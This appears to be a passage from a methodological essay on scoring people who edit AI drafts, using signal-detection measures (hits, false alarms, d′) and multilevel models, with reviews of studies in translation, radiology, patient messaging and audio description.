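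A simple safeguard is to bootstrap by draft. The scorer randomly draws whole drafts from those the editor worked on, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then calculates d′. Repeating this at least a thousand times gives a spread of results that shows the uncertainty in d′. Drawing individual claims instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Treating several judgements from one person as independent causes the same problem. The main significance tests that Ghosh and colleagues ran on over-reliance did this, counting each participant's three judgements as if they came from three people.

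Peh and colleagues add that the draft matters as much as the number of claims in it. The best-known finding about tests based on realistic tasks is that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, and when candidates work with a live AI, its random variation makes scores vary further. Twenty short drafts on different subjects will usually give a better measure of an editor than two long ones with the same total number of claims.

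### Modelling people, drafts and units together

A multilevel probit model handles most of these problems at once. It estimates everyone's sensitivity and criterion from all the data together, while allowing people, drafts and units to differ. For each unit, the model predicts the probability that the editor will change it:

P(change) = Φ(D × x − C + u)

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. The value of x is ½ for a wrong unit and −½ for a right one. D is sensitivity and C is the criterion, and each is made up of an overall average, an amount for the person and an amount for the draft. The term u allows for a unit that attracts more or fewer changes than others of its kind, such as a true figure that looks surprising. If u is 0, the predicted rates for wrong and right units yield exactly the usual formulas for d′ and c.

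As with the simple formulas, broad scoring works best here. A second model of the same kind can then predict whether each change to a wrong unit succeeded.

Separating draft difficulty from editor skill requires several people to edit each draft and each person to edit several drafts. If every editor works on a different draft, a high score could be due to either an easy draft or a skilled editor. To estimate u, the scorer also needs the fixed list of units, so that claim 7 is the same claim for every editor.

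When a person has little data, the model draws their estimate towards the group average. Suppose editors' true sensitivities average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance between editors is then 0.25, and the error variance from one Norvik draft is 0.52. The editor's own result gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.52), or about 0.32, so the estimate moves from 1.53 to about 1.17. After ten such drafts with the same result, the weight is 0.83 and the estimate is 1.44. This weight is also the score's reliability, the share of the variation between editors' scores that reflects real differences. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh and colleagues use to show how longer tests become more reliable, gives the same rise from 0.32 to 0.83.

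Pulling editors' estimates toward the group average also removes most of the need to correct rates of 0 and 1, because the estimate for an editor with no false alarms then uses other editors' data too. However, it can be unfair to an exceptional editor, who will look closer to average than they are until they have edited many drafts. Until then, the score is a poor basis for dismissing or promoting anyone.

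Values of d′ from the model are not directly comparable with those from simple counts. If units of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 1, a d′ of 2 in the model corresponds to about 1.4 in pooled counts, because the simple formula treats the variation between units as noise. Anyone reporting d′ should state which method produced it.

The direction of an effect is also easy to misread. In the raw results of Ghosh and colleagues, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback of the four groups. But from their multilevel model, which allowed for differences between participants, they report that this group was the least accurate, with odds of accurate feedback 0.45 times those of people without a prompt. They also report higher accuracy from the model on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw accuracy was lower. The most likely explanation seems to be that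 the model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would produce both reversals. Comparing the model's predicted rates with the raw rates would reveal this kind of mistake.

### When errors are rare

The biggest limit on all these methods is that good drafts contain few errors to catch. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists assessed AI-drafted and radiologist-written reports without knowing which were which. They found no error in 97.4% of the AI's sentences and 97.7% of the human-written ones. At the AI's rate, a 20-sentence draft contains an average of 0.52 sentences with errors, or about one for every two drafts.

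The radiologists would have left 79.3% of the AI's whole reports as they were. They found an average of 0.29 errors per report, including omissions, and only 0.06 that might affect a patient's care. At these rates, a scorer would need about 170 reports to collect 50 errors of any kind, and more than 800 to collect 50 that might affect care.

Right sentences can't make up for a shortage of wrong ones. Ten 20-sentence drafts at this error rate contain about 5 wrong sentences and 195 right ones. For an editor with the same hit and false-alarm rates as Norvik's, the standard error of d′ is 0.58, not much better than the 0.72 from the single Norvik summary. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only five errors. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take about 81 of these drafts, compared with 13 like the Norvik summary.

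When errors are rare, an editor can also do net harm by spoiling a small share of the correct sentences. At this error rate, an editor who fixes 60% of the wrong sentences does net harm if they spoil more than 1.6% of the correct ones, assuming a spoiled sentence counts as much as a fixed one.

Planting errors provides enough errors to score, but it can also change how people edit. Editors who keep finding errors are likely to lower their criterion, so someone tested on drafts with a quarter of the claims wrong may edit much more freely than at work. The test would then overstate their usual hit rate. Sensitivity should carry over better from the test to work, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

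Scorers could therefore take d′ from the planted drafts and the false-alarm rate from everyday drafts, which have enough right sentences to measure it precisely. Suppose an editor has a d′ of 2 on planted drafts and spoils 1% of right sentences in everyday work. Rearranging the formula gives z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 2 − 2.33 = −0.33, so we should expect this editor to catch about 37% of real errors. This estimate depends heavily on the two bell curves having equal widths, and scorers should check it against any real errors found later.

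## What studies of edited drafts have found

A full score requires counts of both the errors an editor left in the draft and the correct content the editor spoiled, but researchers seldom publish the two together. In many studies, researchers plant errors and report how many of them people caught. Other studies report only how much people changed the draft, or how good the final text was.

### Translators with highlighted errors

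The most detailed data come from QE4PE, a study by Sarti and colleagues that tested whether highlighting suspect words helps people correct machine translations. It involved 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. For each language, three translators supplied the consensus labels, twelve did the main editing and six judged the results. The twelve editors all worked on the same 325 short passages from social media posts and biomedical abstracts, which the open model NLLB had translated.

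Three editors per language worked without highlights. The other nine each saw highlights from one of three sources: the consensus labels, a model trained on human error marks, or the translation model's uncertainty about each word. Because translators differ a lot in speed, the researchers first timed everyone on practice texts, then put a fast, an average and a slow editor in each group.

With 13 planted errors and six editors per condition across the two languages, each condition offered 78 chances to catch an error. The appendix gives percentages, which work out at these counts:

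| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| Consensus labels | 65% | 49 of 78 (63%) |
| Trained model | 62% | 47 of 78 (60%) |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 47 of 78 (60%) |

The 16–20% gain described in the paper is in percentage points. In relative terms, editors with highlights dealt with about 40% more planted errors. The table gives hits and misses, two of the four signal-detection cells. The hits probably include wrong repairs, since the appendix records whether translators edited each error but doesn't list wrong repairs separately.

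Much of the gain from highlights came from one document with three wrong acronyms. Editors without highlights had 18 chances to catch these errors and caught none, while the other groups caught between five and nine. Excluding that document, the catch rates are 57% without highlights and 65% to 70% with them.

Editors didn't always repair highlighted errors either. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, but editors left 31 of the 78 cases alone. The trained model failed to highlight, in either language, a phrase that the researchers had added to a translation. Only three of the six editors who saw that model's highlights dealt with the phrase, while all six editors without highlights did. People may check unmarked text less carefully when other text is highlighted, but six editors are far too few to establish this.

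### Separating good highlights from prompting

Highlights led people to edit Italian translations more and Dutch translations less. The share of characters they changed rose from 5% without highlights to 12–16% with them in Italian, and fell from 14% to 9–11% in Dutch.

This makes it hard to judge the highlights by how often people edited the marked words. People may have edited those words because they contained real problems, or only because they were highlighted. Sarti and colleagues therefore compared each set of highlights with the edits of the translators who had never seen any. If those translators had changed the same words, the highlights were marking real problems. The researchers also made this comparison with random highlights covering a similar share of the text.

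The consensus highlights predicted edits much better than chance. Translators into Italian who never saw them were six times as likely to edit highlighted text as other text, compared with 1.2 times for random highlights. For translators into Dutch, the figures were 2.6 and 1.1.

The same data allow a rough signal-detection analysis. The table counts characters marked by consensus as wrong and all other characters as right. The share of the other text that was edited is calculated from the ratios in the paper.

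| | Marked text edited | Other text edited | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlights not shown | 18% | 3% | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| Italian, highlights shown | 37% | 8% | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Dutch, highlights not shown | 28% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Dutch, highlights shown | 26% | 6% | 0.91 | 1.10 |

In Italian, highlights mostly lowered the criterion. People edited marked text twice as often, but they also edited unmarked text more. In Dutch, people edited marked text about as often as before and unmarked text less, which raised sensitivity. Both d′ values with highlights overstate sensitivity, because the editors could see the labels used in the calculation. Each row also covers only three translators, too few to settle whether cultural factors explain the difference between the languages, as Sarti and colleagues suggest they may.

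Most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. Judging by the counts, they appear to have been mistaken, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by self-report.

### Whether the false alarms can be recovered

The QE4PE paper doesn't report how often translators introduced errors into correct text, but its released data should allow a scorer to calculate this for part of the material. For 148 passages per language, professional annotators marked errors in the machine translation and in all twelve edited versions. A scorer could align each edited version with the machine translation and look for errors in text that had none marked before editing. Text with no marked errors before or after editing would count as correct rejections.

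The published totals suggest that editing introduced some errors. For Dutch, the annotators marked 134 errors in the machine's output and an average of 134 in the versions edited with the trained model's highlights. Readability errors rose from 28 to 47, so at least 19 of the 47 were not among the readability errors marked in the original. Some of these may reflect inconsistent annotation, since the annotators could easily have overlooked a clumsy phrase in one version and marked it in another.

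### Counting errors only at the end

Repairs and new errors may have cancelled out in the Dutch totals, and only the breakdown by type suggests this. A study that publishes only a total error count for the final text doesn't provide even that evidence.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a standard template for half the scans and from a simulated AI draft for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and introduce one to three errors into half of the drafts. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

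Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts. That drop was statistically significant, although one reader's average time went up.

This design is reasonable for a small trial of a workflow, but it provides very little evidence about repair. An average of 0.27 errors per report over 30 reports is eight errors. If the drafts contained 30 planted errors in all (the paper gives only the range per draft), the readers may have corrected 22, missed eight and introduced none, which would be over-reliance. Or they may have corrected all 30 and introduced eight of their own. Any combination of missed and introduced errors that totals eight gives the same average.

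The study's design would have allowed Acosta and colleagues to separate errors that readers introduced from errors they failed to correct. If the draft had no planted errors, a false statement in the signed report would probably be the reader's own. For drafts with planted errors, the researchers could have checked whether each one remained in the signed report. They compared each kind of draft separately with the standard template and found no significant differences, but they don't give the counts.

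The same problem affects before-and-after figures from real notes. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining 7.8% could include errors that the checkers introduced. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the checker has to notice that something is missing.

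### Accepting and dismissing suggestions

An earlier experiment tracked individual errors instead of counting them at the end. For *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built InkSync, an editor in which a chatbot proposes changes to a document and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. To ensure errors occurred, they alternated between an ordinary prompt and one telling the model to introduce subtle factual errors. The 35 participants adapted travel emails for destinations such as Madagascar and Jordan, first without and then with a feature that warned them about new information and offered web searches to check it.

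| | Without warnings | With warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate suggestions per session | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate suggestions per session | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Inaccurate suggestions kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's introduction says that checking reduced the number of accepted inaccurate edits by 44%, but the table shows a drop of about a quarter. The 44% figure is roughly the share of inaccurate edits kept out. When another participant also audited the finished email, the two stages together stopped or flagged 73% of the inaccurate suggestions.

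Laban and colleagues report how many accurate suggestions the system made, but not how many of them users dismissed. A warning on every piece of new information could well make people dismiss more suggestions, both accurate and inaccurate, so the rise from 23.4% to 43.5% may reflect better judgement, more suspicion or both. The models are long out of date, but most later studies also leave out the number of accurate suggestions dismissed.

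### Patient messages and clinical notes

Research on AI-drafted messages to patients has grown quickly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, few doctors used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. The studies usually measured edit distance and message length, neither of which shows whether an edit corrected anything.

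*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they discarded, so clinicians tended to choose the better drafts. Wrong names and incomplete answers were rarer in the used drafts, but a few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common. Those increases were at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 messages, so they only weakly suggest that clinicians overlook subtle errors. The analysis also didn't examine what clinicians changed after choosing a draft, and they may have corrected every error before sending it.

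Edits to clinical notes are also hard to score because a reader who wasn't at the appointment can't always tell whether an edit corrected an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* sorts clinicians' changes to AI-written notes into five themes. Clinicians changed names, doses and test details, which may have been errors, but they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved information under other headings. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use such tools, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they correct nearly all of it. If those reports are accurate, doctors edit many notes that contain no error. Under broad scoring, they would have a high false-alarm rate even if those edits were harmless.

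The cataract study by Sharma and colleagues describes the edits in more detail than most. Across the edited answers, they counted 27 corrections, 63 deletions, 43 additions and 9 rewordings. One correction shortened the advised fast before surgery from six hours, which suits a general anaesthetic, to the two hours needed for a local one. They also found informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes in nine of the answers that surgeons could edit by hand. This count covers only damage to the language. For medical content, they have only ratings of the final answers, in which raters judged as harmful 14 of the answers written from scratch and 7 of those edited by hand.

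This evidence doesn't cover legal drafts or code, although code would suit the method well. A test that failed on the AI's version and passes on the edited one counts as a hit, and a test that passed before and fails now counts as a false alarm, which software engineers call a regression. Teams that run automatic tests on each version may already have both counts. For legal text, a scorer could start with the citations, since anyone with the right database can check whether a case exists and supports the point.

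### What people edit when nobody labels the errors

Two studies of other prose show that the amount of editing reveals little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI wrote paragraphs expressing them. The researchers asked people to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited 23% of the time, mostly lightly. An untouched paragraph could be a correct rejection, if it already reflected the person's opinion, or a miss, if it didn't, and only that person could say which.

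*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) compares edits to AI-written and human-written abstracts, which most studies don't do. Authors' edits to the AI-written abstracts were about 63 characters smaller. Authors may trust AI text more, or the AI text may have needed less work. Frequent use of AI and high trust in it made little difference to how much people edited, which favours the second explanation, but drafts with labelled errors would provide a much better test.

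### Novices describing videos

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to showing both kinds of mistake in the same edited drafts. Thirty beginners wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each described one video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two of the drafts came from a prompt that simply asked for a description of the scene, and two came from a fuller prompt with professional guidelines.

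The better drafts still contained errors that few editors fixed. An origami description included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and one of 13 editors corrected it. A neuroscience description put a drawn circle in the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors changed the sentence. One of them only deleted the word "center", which may not count as a repair under strict scoring.

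Both draft descriptions of a cooking video left out a prominent on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 people who wrote their own description, 14 included it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, compared with only one of the six who edited the worse draft. The groups are small, but the wide gap suggests that people working from a draft can overlook things they would have noticed without one. Those with the worse draft may have missed the instruction because they were busy correcting other errors.

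Editors can also replace a detail that has a source with one that has none. In an example from Do and colleagues, an editor changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup". The video shows only a red sauce, but the AI had taken "chili sauce" from the video's written description, which the editing screen didn't display. Do and colleagues don't count how often such edits happened.

Of the editors' 719 deletions, all classified by reason, 594 removed a description because another nearby already covered the same thing, and only 19 removed one because it was untrue. A scorer who treated every deletion as a response to an error would misread most of them.

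### Repairs made with a second AI

All these studies treat repairs as the person's own work, which is now doubtful whenever the editor has an AI assistant and the source document. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current model with the source corrected every error in all 10 runs of one task and all 5 runs of another. With so few runs, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 74% and 55%, respectively.

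Peh and colleagues use a formula from test theory to show how an assistant's success hides differences between people. The "AI floor" of a task, written *c*, is the success rate of the best strategy that needs almost no effort or skill, such as pasting everything into the assistant. If *F* is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, and everyone else falls back on that strategy, the chance of passing is

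P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

When *c* is close to 1, nearly everyone passes. When it is 0.5, a task gives only a third as much information about people whose ability matches its difficulty as it would if *c* were 0, so a test needs three times as many tasks. The problem doesn't affect every checking task equally, and one of those studied held up against all the low-effort strategies tested.

An assistant that is told the results of a check can do better than one told only to be careful. *PaperAnchor* (2026), a small study, tested an AI agent that writes up research and had to correct planted errors in the numbers. With a rule in its prompt, the agent corrected 11 of 36 errors. With feedback on its numbers, it corrected all 36. A second trial separated errors that flattered the results from neutral slips in the last digit. Without any check, the agent corrected 14 of 24 flattering errors and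 3 of 12 neutral ones. With feedback, it corrected them all. The agent did not make any correct number wrong in either trial. Most studies of people do not report this kind of error.

A second AI can miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so an editor who followed the pooled advice might fix nearly all the errors but also change much that was right.

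A person can also find an error and leave the repair to the AI. In one part of the cataract study, surgeons could change drafts only by giving the AI instructions. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and the researchers found five cases where the AI did not do what it was told. In one case, a surgeon told it to remove the third sentence of an answer, and it deleted the second. Scoring the edited answer could then record a miss and a false alarm even though the surgeon had judged correctly. The screen highlighted each change, which helped surgeons notice and undo these mistakes.

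An employer who only wants a correct document may not care who made the repair. But if the score is meant to describe a person, the scorer should also run the assistant alone on the same draft and source, and publish its hits and false alarms beside the editor's. If the assistant alone fixes all five errors in the Norvik summary without spoiling any correct text, an editor with the same score has not shown any skill at checking.

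### Which cells the studies filled

None of the eight studies of people in the first part of this table gives a false-alarm rate. Three studies of related tasks do: Koponen and Salmi's study of translation students, the proofreading experiment on office chairs, and EduPanel, in which people judged an AI's ratings.

| Study | Hits and misses | False alarms and correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| **People working with AI text** | | |
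| Sarti and colleagues | Yes, for 13 planted errors | Not reported, but partly recoverable |
| Acosta and colleagues | Surviving and new errors combined | Surviving and new errors combined |
| Laban and colleagues | Yes, for inaccurate suggestions | No |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* | No, only errors in used and discarded drafts | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Corrections counted, misses not | Language slips only |
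| *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* | No | No |
| *Accepted with Minor Revisions* | No | No |
| Do and colleagues | For a few selected errors | Examples only |
| **AI working alone** | | |
| Peh and colleagues | Yes | Not reported |
| *PaperAnchor* | Yes | No false alarms |
| Litvak | Yes | No |
| **Neighbouring tasks** | | |
| Koponen and Salmi | Yes | Yes |
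| Kang and colleagues (proofreading) | Yes | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues (EduPanel) | Yes | Yes |
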